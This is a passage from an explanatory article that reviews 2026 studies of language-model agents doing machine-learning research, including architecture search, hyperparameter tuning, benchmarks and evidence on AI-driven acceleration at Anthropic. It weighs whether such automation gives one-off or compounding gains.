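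Conventional searches still beat AgentNAS on some tasks. On seven of the tasks, the language model was given the data but no information about the subject. The best of six conventional searches had a lower error on four of these, including 1.9% against 3.5% on a puzzle made from handwritten digits. AgentNAS had a lower error on the other three, which the benchmark's designers had chosen because experts would struggle to design networks for them. The main comparison used one run per task, so some of the narrower results might change with another random seed.

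*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) drops both the conventional search and the seed. One agent proposes ideas, another writes the code, and the system keeps every network in a family tree. To decide which branch to extend, it averages only the best scores in each. Suppose one branch has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and another has 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The second has the higher overall average, 0.55 against 0.50, but the first has the higher average for its top two scores, 0.85 against 0.60. A search that needs one excellent network should extend the first. Its low scores mostly reflect failed experiments, which do no harm beyond the computation they used.

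The resulting networks had an average error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10, lower than that of any other searched design in the team's comparison. NASNet-A had reached 2.65% in 2017. But the best of Yang and colleagues' random cells, trained with every common trick, had an error of 1.85%. The training procedures differ, so this doesn't prove that the new networks are worse, but it does mean that CIFAR-10 can no longer show much about how good a search is.

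### Changing a network during training

All these systems finish one training run before they try the next design. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (November 2026), from the company doubleAI, describes an agent that changes the network during a run. The agent examines the network's internal values, looks for things the network is failing to learn, and adds a small program, which doubleAI calls a code layer, as a new layer. Gradient descent still trains everything else, including how much the network relies on each code layer.

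The approach suits problems with exact rules. A Transformer that learns to sort lists of four and eight numbers may fail on lists of six, because the patterns it learned hold only for the lengths it was trained on. A sorting program works for any length. On a collection of classical algorithms written out as text, code layers raised accuracy at such in-between sizes from 33% to 79%, while training the unmodified network for twice as long did not solve the problem. It is less clear how much code layers can help with ordinary language, where few rules are exact. doubleAI also tried the method on nanochat, where the agent devised its own way to measure which missing component would help the network most.

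In the largest test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model with openly available weights, was the agent and modified itself. It added a layer that reads the model's internal values, and its accuracy on two mathematics contests from 2026 rose from 64% to 71%. The contests have about 60 problems in total, so the gain is only about four problems. The model proposed its own improvement, which the image networks in earlier searches did not do. For the gains to compound, the altered model would have to be better at designing the next layer, and a higher mathematics score is only indirect evidence of that.

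## Language-model search tested against simpler methods

When a language-model agent improves a training program, a simpler method might have found the same gain. Comparisons with random baselines revealed this problem in architecture search, and in 2026 several teams ran similar tests on language models. Agents limited to a list of settings did worse than conventional tuners when both had hundreds of trials. Language-model agents did better with few trials, or when the useful change was not on any list of settings.

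### Conventional tuners on the autoresearch task

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's five-minute autoresearch task. A program scanned the training file for named constants and found 14 hyperparameters, including the number of layers, the batch size and four learning rates, and people set the range for each. Each method ran three times with different random seeds, with 24 hours of training time per run on one graphics processor. All began with Karpathy's settings, which scored about 0.991 bits per byte. The 24 hours excluded the time language models took to generate their answers, which favoured the methods that used them.

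| Method | Could change | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Standard deviation between seeds | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | any code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
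| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 differed by 0.0002, far less than the spread between seeds. CMA-ES was also within the spread of both, so the three methods effectively tied. The paper's abstract says that code editing does not close the gap to the classical methods, which is too strong for the Opus result. Random search was about 0.010 worse than TPE and the Opus agent, well outside the spread, and improved on the starting score by only a quarter as much as TPE.

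More than half of the random settings here needed too much memory to run, whereas almost every design in the DARTS search space was good. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid such settings. LLAMBO, a method that uses a language model inside Bayesian optimization, was given the results of all earlier trials but still ran out of memory in 48% of trials in one version and 61% in the other. The agent restricted to 14 settings explored too little. Its average step between trials was about a seventh of TPE's, and it barely improved on Karpathy's settings.

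The comparison covers a single task, and most of the language-model runs used Qwen models with reasoning mode off. None of the agents could look up papers or documentation. In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues extended the experiments to five to eight seeds per method, added Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and attached a caveat to their original three-seed results.

The 14 settings also limit what any tuner can achieve. Recursive's system could add new components, and its lead over TPE is more than 20 times Centaur's, though the comparison is rough because Recursive's system ran in a different set-up. TPE could tune the size of the token table that Recursive's system added, but someone would first have to think of adding the table.

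### A tuner that consults a language model

Centaur, the best method in the comparison, is a hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues designed themselves. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. In about 30% of trials, a language model also receives the proposal, the current CMA-ES centre, step size and covariance matrix, the five best results, and the last 20 trials. The language model can replace the proposal with its own, and nearly always does. CMA-ES is then updated with the result in the usual way, whether the settings came from it or from the language model.

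In one trial, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 sequences at a time, with 133,143 tokens in each full batch. The language model changed these numbers to 64 and 131,072, both powers of two, which suit the hardware. It also shortened the attention windows to save memory and raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The revised settings produced the best score of that run so far. CMA-ES has no built-in information about processors or attention, so it would have had to find such settings by trial and error.

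The language model proposed 32% of the trials in that run and produced 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were, on average, no more productive than those of CMA-ES. They may have helped indirectly by moving the search towards better regions.

With Opus 4.6, Centaur beat TPE by 0.0029. That difference is larger than either method's spread, but with only three seeds each, it isn't statistically significant by the usual threshold. With a Qwen model of only 0.8 billion weights, Centaur scored 0.9766, which beat TPE by 0.0002 and is effectively the same. The paper bases its claim that such a small model is enough to beat every classical method on this difference.

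The share of trials given to the language model mattered at least as much as the model's size. With 10% of the trials, the smallest Qwen model scored 0.9744, close to the Opus result. With 80%, the larger Qwen model scored 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone. Each figure comes from two seeds.

In *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026), a language model writes the structure of an algorithm, including any momentum or restarts, and CMA-ES tunes its numerical parameters. On standard mathematical test functions, this did far better than having the language model choose both.

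### When trials are scarce

Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite result in *AgentHPOBench*. They took 30 recent machine-learning projects and gave each method five attempts to improve the settings, using about a tenth of the original training budget per attempt. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting settings, and 1 means matching the developers' reported result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305. Random search scored −0.034 and TPE −0.113.

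The number of trials probably explains much of the disagreement. Methods in the autoresearch comparison typically ran 300 or more trials. TPE needs results before it can distinguish good regions from bad ones, and five trials provide very few. A language model can suggest a roughly sensible learning rate before the first trial.

The scoring also favours agents, because *AgentHPOBench* counts the last attempt instead of the best. If five attempts score 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, the benchmark records −0.2, although anyone using a tuner would keep the settings that scored 0.5. An agent can return to its best settings for the final attempt, which random search cannot do.

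*VEHBench* (2026), a test of designing devices that harvest energy from vibration, supports the explanation about the number of trials. CMA-ES did worse than most leading language models with six trials, but its results improved considerably with 40. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) tested problems where prior knowledge helps less. Three language models did worse than CMA-ES and Centaur on mathematical functions with five settings and on physical problems where good solutions are isolated. The models kept searching near their best result so far, even when the researchers told them to behave like Bayesian optimizers.

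### Sampling without evolution

Systems such as AlphaEvolve use complex procedures to choose which programs the language model builds on. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether these procedures help. Its simplest baseline asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best. Another, sequential conditioned sampling, works in batches. It shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and asks for new ones.

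A study compared independent and sequential sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open system from Sakana AI that resembles AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of \$20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both beat it on eight of ten programming problems about scheduling, routing and similar tasks. The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change.

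Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two, so learning from earlier attempts did help there. Even independent sampling is much stronger than random search over network designs, because every sample comes from a model trained on code and mathematics. These results suggest that the language model's knowledge accounts for most of the performance and that elaborate selection adds little.

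How people set up a problem mattered more than which search method they used. In one of the nine problems, the goal was to find the smallest possible value of a mathematical bound. All the methods lowered the known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement nearly 20 times as large as the first. Expert advice in the instructions also helped ShinkaEvolve, which matched its published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

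Gideoni and colleagues also found that noise can mislead a search. They used several methods to design scaffolds, which are fixed sequences of calls to a language model, for answering questions from a mathematics contest. The winning scaffolds lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on new questions. A hand-made scaffold that asked the model the same question several times and took the most common answer lost about five, and did better than all of them. The searches had chosen scaffolds partly because they got lucky, as Li and Talwalkar had found with DARTS cells.

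Later results are more mixed. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) compared independent sampling with 12 simple methods that build on earlier results, using newer Gemini models for some tasks. Independent sampling beat some of the 12 but not all, and the best method varied by task. Three well-known systems, including ShinkaEvolve, did not consistently beat the simple methods. Those three systems improved by 2% to 21%, with the same total budget, when they started with a round of independent sampling and then refined the best results.

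Guided search can also save computation. *AutoMem* (2026) used a language model to design memory systems for agents. Its best design answered 71.5% of questions correctly on a standard test, compared with 69.7% for the best random design, and the search used about half as many tokens. The difference in accuracy is small, but saving tokens is useful when every test requires running an agent on many questions.

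### Architecture changes and tuning in two large logs

The tests so far leave open whether agents use their freedom to change the architecture, and whether doing so helps. Li (2026) argues that they do use it in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, which analyses 10,469 experiments run by Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro over 27 days. The agents built systems to recognize collisions in dashcam videos. They could combine six pretrained image or video models with five kinds of network for following events over time, and could vary many training settings. Li found that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores and the other settings 6%.

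That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. When Li compared equal numbers of experiments from each architecture, the share fell to 50%. Most of the share came from choosing V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video model, over models trained on still images. Among experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of network on top explained only 3.5% of the variation. The share also reflects the available options more than the agents' skill. On a second dataset, where no agent was involved, Li attributed 75% of the variation among 31 randomly chosen experiments to architecture.

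The direct comparison with random search is more relevant. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random designs. Average precision measures how well a system ranks collisions above other clips. But Li started counting the agents' experiments after people had fixed the last of four serious bugs. By then the agents had thousands of earlier results to draw on, while random search had none. Li is also connected to Orze, the software that ran the search.

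Because of one bug, 8,730 experiments were evaluated on contaminated test data. Another caused the agents' choice of loss function to be ignored. The language models fixed 52 of 64 crashes at the first attempt, but these bugs caused no crash, and the agents kept experimenting until people found the bugs.

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) separated the effects of architecture and tuning more carefully. Wijaya ran 3,106 experiments with a reduced version of autoresearch, in which the agent was GPT-5.4 and the models had about 8.6 million weights. In some runs the agent could change anything in the training file, and in others it was told not to change the architecture. Other runs trained random architectures with the default training settings. The data were English text, proteins and SMILES strings, which describe molecules as short sequences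 of characters.

| Data | Original program (bits per byte) | Agent, tuning only | Agent, any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1.153 | 1.147 | 1.123 |
| Molecules (SMILES) | 0.596 | 0.581 | 0.586 |

On English text, architecture changes supplied 81% of the gain. On molecules, the agent did better when it could tune but not change the architecture, probably because the original architecture was already good enough and trying to change it used up trials. On proteins, the differences were too small to tell which approach worked better.

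Architecture changes helped on English, but the experiment doesn't establish that a language model was needed to find them. The agent's advantage over random architectures was statistically significant on molecules but not on English, where there were only three random runs for comparison. The most useful changes were also familiar, such as gates in the feed-forward part and sharing keys and values between attention heads.

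Wijaya reports that all 41 of the agent's changes transferred to the other kinds of data, meaning they made results less than 1% worse there. This is a loose standard, since the agent's entire gain was only 2.6% on English and 1.7% on molecules. The five-minute test also predicted the results of longer training only moderately well. Across 20 architectures trained on molecules, rankings after five minutes and after two hours had a correlation of 0.54. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that worked for weeks on one architecture project. The agent's problems included long plateaus, fixation on earlier ideas, excessive caution after failures and "cross-scale anti-transfer".

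### Changing how a model learns

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) built *AI4AI-Bench* to test whether an agent that edits code does anything a tuner couldn't. It contains ten research projects, each with its own method for training or modifying a model, such as reinforcement learning, learning from human preferences or removing unneeded weights. An agent has four hours on one processor to improve the method and can check its ideas with a quick test. The benchmark then discards any models the agent trained, runs the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the result with an evaluation that the agent could not run.

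The ten projects use different measures, so the benchmark converts each to a common scale. A model that knows nothing about the task scores 0, the project's original method scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. For a measure such as accuracy, a result $x$ that beats the original result $x_b$ scores

$$0.1+0.9\,\frac{x-x_b}{x^*-x_b},$$

where $x^*$ is the perfect value.

Chi and colleagues tested six language models at various levels of reasoning effort, 29 combinations in all. The mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, 0.250, and reached 0.288 at medium effort. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent made the project worse or produced no usable model.

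These scores are low partly because a score of 1 requires a perfect result. In one project, a language model with 1.5 billion weights learns to solve programming problems, and the original method gets 12.7% of them right. Doubling that to 25.4% would be a large improvement but would score only 0.23. Another project measures perplexity on ordinary text, where a perfect value of 1 would require predicting every word with certainty. A score's distance from 1 therefore measures the gap to a theoretical limit, which in some projects no researcher could reach. It doesn't measure the gap between agents and human experts, because the benchmark includes no human attempts. Comparing scores with 0.1, the original method's score, is more informative because that method ran on the same hardware with the same time limit.

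Another language model sorted the agents' changes into two groups. Some affect only how a run goes, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep. Others affect how the model learns, through the loss, the examples, the source of correct answers or the update rule. Among the 263 submissions whose changes it could classify, the 141 that changed only the run averaged 0.126, compared with 0.226 for the 122 that changed how the model learns.

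Better models were more likely to change the learning, so the gap does not measure the effect of that choice alone. One project, in which a model learns to solve board puzzles by reinforcement learning, also accounts for much of the gap. Several agents wrote a program to work out the best moves and trained the model to copy them, which gave a perfect or nearly perfect score. This works only where a program can compute the right answer. Without this project, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. In another project, the original method removes weights without any further training. One agent added training afterwards and cut the perplexity from 53.4 to about 13, a gain that came partly from the extra training.

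With more reasoning effort, agents made more ambitious changes and scored higher on average. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of the increase came from agents completing the task more often, since 12 of the 19 attempts that scored zero were at the two lowest settings. But Opus 5 scored lower at maximum effort (0.225) than at medium (0.288), mainly because it solved the puzzle project at medium but not at maximum.

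All 29 combinations were language-model agents, so the benchmark cannot show whether TPE would have matched the submissions that changed only the run. The scores date from August 2026, and developers have since released stronger models than the GPT-5.6, Claude 5 and Kimi K3 models tested. A stronger model can make a large difference. In Prime Intellect's optimizer contest, Claude Fable 5 got much further than Opus 5.

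## What the earlier record implies for language-model-driven research

Architecture search and learned optimizers also promised to speed up AI research, and neither set off runaway progress. People who expect the same of language-model agents can argue from that precedent:

1. Earlier automated design produced one-off gains.
2. Research by language models shares the features that kept those gains from compounding.
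3. Research by language models will therefore produce one-off gains too.

The record supports the opening premise but contains few real tests of it. Most of the earlier systems could not have helped find their successors, so they show only what happens without feedback. The optimizers that trained one another in 2021 had feedback, but the experiment ended without showing whether they would have kept improving past the best existing methods. The argument therefore depends mainly on how closely language-model agents resemble the older systems.

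### AutoML again, or something new

Nathan Lambert did his PhD between 2017 and 2022, when AutoML was in fashion. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he recalls that the excitement never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top AI researchers any time soon, because those researchers mostly contribute intuition and skill in managing complexity.

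Lambert gives three conditions for runaway self-improvement: models must keep improving their successors, each improvement must be bigger than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency to friction. He accepts that models are now central to AI development but thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

Much of this friction arises because researchers have to improve many abilities at once, not just one number. An agent can lower a model's loss, but that doesn't guarantee people will find the model more useful. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge of post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also doubts that adding agents will help for long. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think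 of 300 tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions, which fits Prime Intellect's finding that nearly all the models in its contest proposed the same good ideas.

When critics said that autoresearch had rediscovered part of AutoML, Karpathy replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", as Kahn reports. His reasons were that a language model can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and use the internet.

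TPE and evolutionary search already learned from earlier experiments. On Karpathy's own five-minute task, TPE also tied with an agent that could edit any code, so "useless" is too strong a word for the older methods where people know which settings to tune. The freedom to write new code is a real difference, and Recursive's system used it to add a component that nobody had listed in advance. But autoresearch closely resembles the older searches in that its agent improves a much smaller model and leaves itself unchanged.

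Karpathy acknowledges that a leading laboratory's training code is far more complex than his 630 lines, but says that extending the method to many agents and larger models is "just engineering". Lambert objects that agents sharing the same knowledge and competing for the same chips will duplicate one another's work.

### Which of the old limits remain

Language-model-driven research can avoid some of the old limits and still stall if one remaining limit is enough to stop it. Each of the five explanations from the earlier record therefore needs its own check.

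A model that writes code can change things that architecture search held fixed, including the data. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, observe that past breakthroughs often paired a new method with new data. Examples include AlexNet with the ImageNet photographs in 2012 and large Transformers with text from the web. A search that holds the data fixed cannot find such pairs.

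Agents might still stay close to known designs out of habit, as they did in Prime Intellect's contest, but results in mathematics show that AI systems can go beyond them. As Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published a method in October 2026 that multiplies two large $n\times n$ matrices in about $n^{2.25}$ operations, compared with the $n^{2.37}$ or so that decades of human work had reached. For matrices with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, the new method needs about a third as many operations. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) describes OpenAI's faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The new method takes about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ steps, compared with about $n\log n$ for the standard one. For a million data points, again ignoring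 constants, that is 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million.

These algorithms went beyond adjusting settings that people had listed, and many researchers had expected a different answer for matrices. They are strong evidence against the idea that AI can only recombine known methods. They are weaker evidence about AI's ability to design neural networks, because a proof checker can confirm a mathematical result exactly, while a new training method needs an expensive and noisy test. The formulas also leave out constant factors, which can make a method slower at practical sizes, so these results don't show that AI training will get faster.

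The results also show how an original discovery can give a one-off gain. According to Maier, OpenAI proved in November that no method for large matrices can have an exponent below 2.25, and formalized the exponent in the proof checker Lean. It also proved a matching lower bound for the Fourier transform in the standard model for such computations. Future systems can reduce the constants but cannot repeat the main improvement.

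Research driven by language models mostly no longer starts from nothing, as earlier searches often did. A language model has learned from much of the published literature, an agent can read the log of its earlier experiments, and developers can train the next model on what the last one found. This accumulated knowledge removes a limit that mattered in large search spaces like Lion's, but it doesn't guarantee original ideas.

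Companies also have more reason to look for better algorithms than they did during the heyday of architecture search, when they could usually gain more from larger models than from better designs. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He adds that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an outside source, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. That is faster than the roughly fourfold yearly growth in training computation that Eth and Davidson reported, so better algorithms are no longer a minor alternative to scale.

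The best reason to expect the old pattern is still that reliable tests need a lot of computing power. An agent can choose its experiments more carefully and write faster code for them, but it still needs chips to train a large model. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on software progress, discusses recent evidence on this in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled through extra research labour, without faster growth in computing power. Davidson says this rules out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour almost worthless. The evidence doesn't rule out that a shortage will begin to matter later, or that progress depends on algorithms that work only at ever larger scales.

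### Share of the work and speed of progress

The remaining explanation was that automated design covered only a small share of AI development, and language models now cover much more of it. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its headline figure from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing. The filing also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

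Anthropic also tried to measure the parts of research other than coding. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported the main result, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development.

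A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic concluded that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, chat messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated each type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

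The figure rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, an increase too large for moderate errors in the ratings to erase. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work but fully autonomous in none of it. But a Claude model rated the work of Claude models, and a count of tasks doesn't show which tasks limit progress.

When AI does a large share of the work, the increase in speed can be much smaller. An October 2025 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research included a guess that AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a similar pattern, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company said that Claude wrote a large majority of its merged code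 and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

### A doubling at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

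The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's view that this figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

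METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Globaia, which summarized the findings, adds that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

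A doubled pace of progress is also not by itself a sign of AI improving AI, because capabilities have sped up before with another likely cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts around then, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

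If AI did cause most of the recent doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The gains from better algorithms and more training computation multiply, so the sixfold and fourfold yearly gains above combine to 24-fold a year. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, or $24^2=576$-fold. If training computation still grows only fourfold, algorithms must improve 144-fold, which is 2.8 times their old pace because $6^{2.8}$ is about 144. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times.

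Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computation matter equally, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of their product. With computation growing as before, discoveries come 2.8 times as fast only if labour becomes about $2.8^2=8$ times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

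Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double overall AI progress vary widely. Anthropic earlier estimated that it would take a roughly 40-fold gain, about ten times what it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, disputes that estimate and guesses that speeding up each researcher fivefold would be enough. The range is this wide because nobody has measured how far labour can replace computation in AI research, so staff reports of higher productivity are not enough to determine how fast the models are improving.

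### What people still contribute

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI also expects overall progress to increase more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments.

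Weston and Foerster, of Meta, think AI developers should build on this division of work. They argue that humans and AI systems currently have different strengths, and that a system designed to collaborate on research would find important new methods sooner than one designed to work alone. Keeping people involved would also give them more chances to steer the research and notice when its goal is wrong. They recommend training and testing models for research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors.

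They offer this as a position, without an experiment comparing the two approaches. The hybrid tuners give it limited support. Centaur did best when a language model replaced only some of CMA-ES's proposals, but neither partner was human. A lasting need for human judgement would also limit the speed-up, as Amdahl's law implies. By this reasoning, joint research could be the faster approach now but become the slower one as models improve.

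Models are also getting better at the judgement that Lambert considers central to research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude and a human researcher each chose a next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was at least as good as the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is closer to directing research than writing code is, but it is much narrower than choosing which problem to work on.

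### A faster pace and a rising pace

METR's result is compatible with three very different futures. Suppose that a laboratory's best model used to gain 10 points a year on some index, and that AI then doubles the pace:

| Year | One-off gain | Lasting faster pace | Compounding gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why one year of doubled progress is not enough to predict what follows. In the one-off case, AI quickly finds improvements that people had missed, such as fixes for inefficient code and badly chosen settings, and progress returns to its old pace once these run out. Karpathy's agent found improvements of this kind in nanochat.

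Even the middle case would go beyond the earlier record. Cotra argues that if discoveries keep getting harder, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new speed. Progress that stayed at double its earlier speed for several years would therefore be evidence of feedback, though of feedback too weak to produce a runaway process.

Davidson separates this feedback into stages that researchers can measure. A better model supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. If doubling software quality quadruples effective labour, but computing power for experiments stays fixed and matters as much as labour, total effort only doubles. Progress then slows if the next doubling of software quality requires cumulative effort to more than double. With returns to research of 0.8, each doubling of software quality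 takes 19% longer than the last. If each doubling instead multiplies effective labour by eight, and the other assumptions stay the same, each takes 16% less time than the last.

Given the evidence from Anthropic, Davidson thinks the link from better models to more labour looks much stronger than he had believed, and the other links only somewhat stronger. He now expects AI to automate its own research sooner, but says that progress after that "could go either way".

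### Measurements that would separate them

The most direct test would be to give a new model and its predecessor the same training code and computing budget, then measure how much each reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Prime Intellect's contest was a small version of this test. Starting both models from the same code shows whether the new one is the better researcher, but not whether gains compound, because the easy improvements are still available to both.

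For that, each new model would have to start from the code its predecessor had improved. If three successive models with equal budgets cut the required computation by a further 10%, 15% and 22%, the gains would be growing even though the easy improvements were disappearing. Cuts of 10%, 6% and 3% would point to a one-off gain. A control group would use the oldest model for all three rounds, to show how much of the later progress came from the newer models being better researchers. The improvements would also have to hold up in large training runs, since many small-scale gains in the older record did not.

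Over longer periods, laboratories could track what they gain from better algorithms separately from what they gain by buying chips. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines the two in a measure called effective compute. It is how many times more computation an older model would have needed to match a newer one if developers had kept the older algorithms and had about three months to adapt them. If effective compute rose 24-fold and the newer model used four times as much computation, better algorithms account for the remaining factor of six. If the gains were compounding, this algorithmic factor would keep growing from year to year without faster growth in experimental computation or staff.

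Counts of activity cannot show how much agents contribute to research progress. In November 2026, OpenAI published a second set of figures on research acceleration, which covered agent use, lines of code, numbers of experiments and the company's scores on a capabilities index. Agents can multiply the number of experiments by repeating one another's ideas, so only the capability scores come close to measuring progress. A more useful activity measure would count how many of the changes in a finished model's training recipe an agent had proposed, weighted by how much each one helped.

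Capability is also becoming harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* for the abilities most relevant to AI research. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, a natural measure, doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. One precaution is to use several measures at once, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does with four, including the length of tasks models can complete and a combined mathematics score.

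Comparing successive models would require data that only the laboratories have. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. If the evaluators could publish growth rates and the results of controlled comparisons, outsiders could check for compounding directly instead of inferring it from how much code Claude writes.
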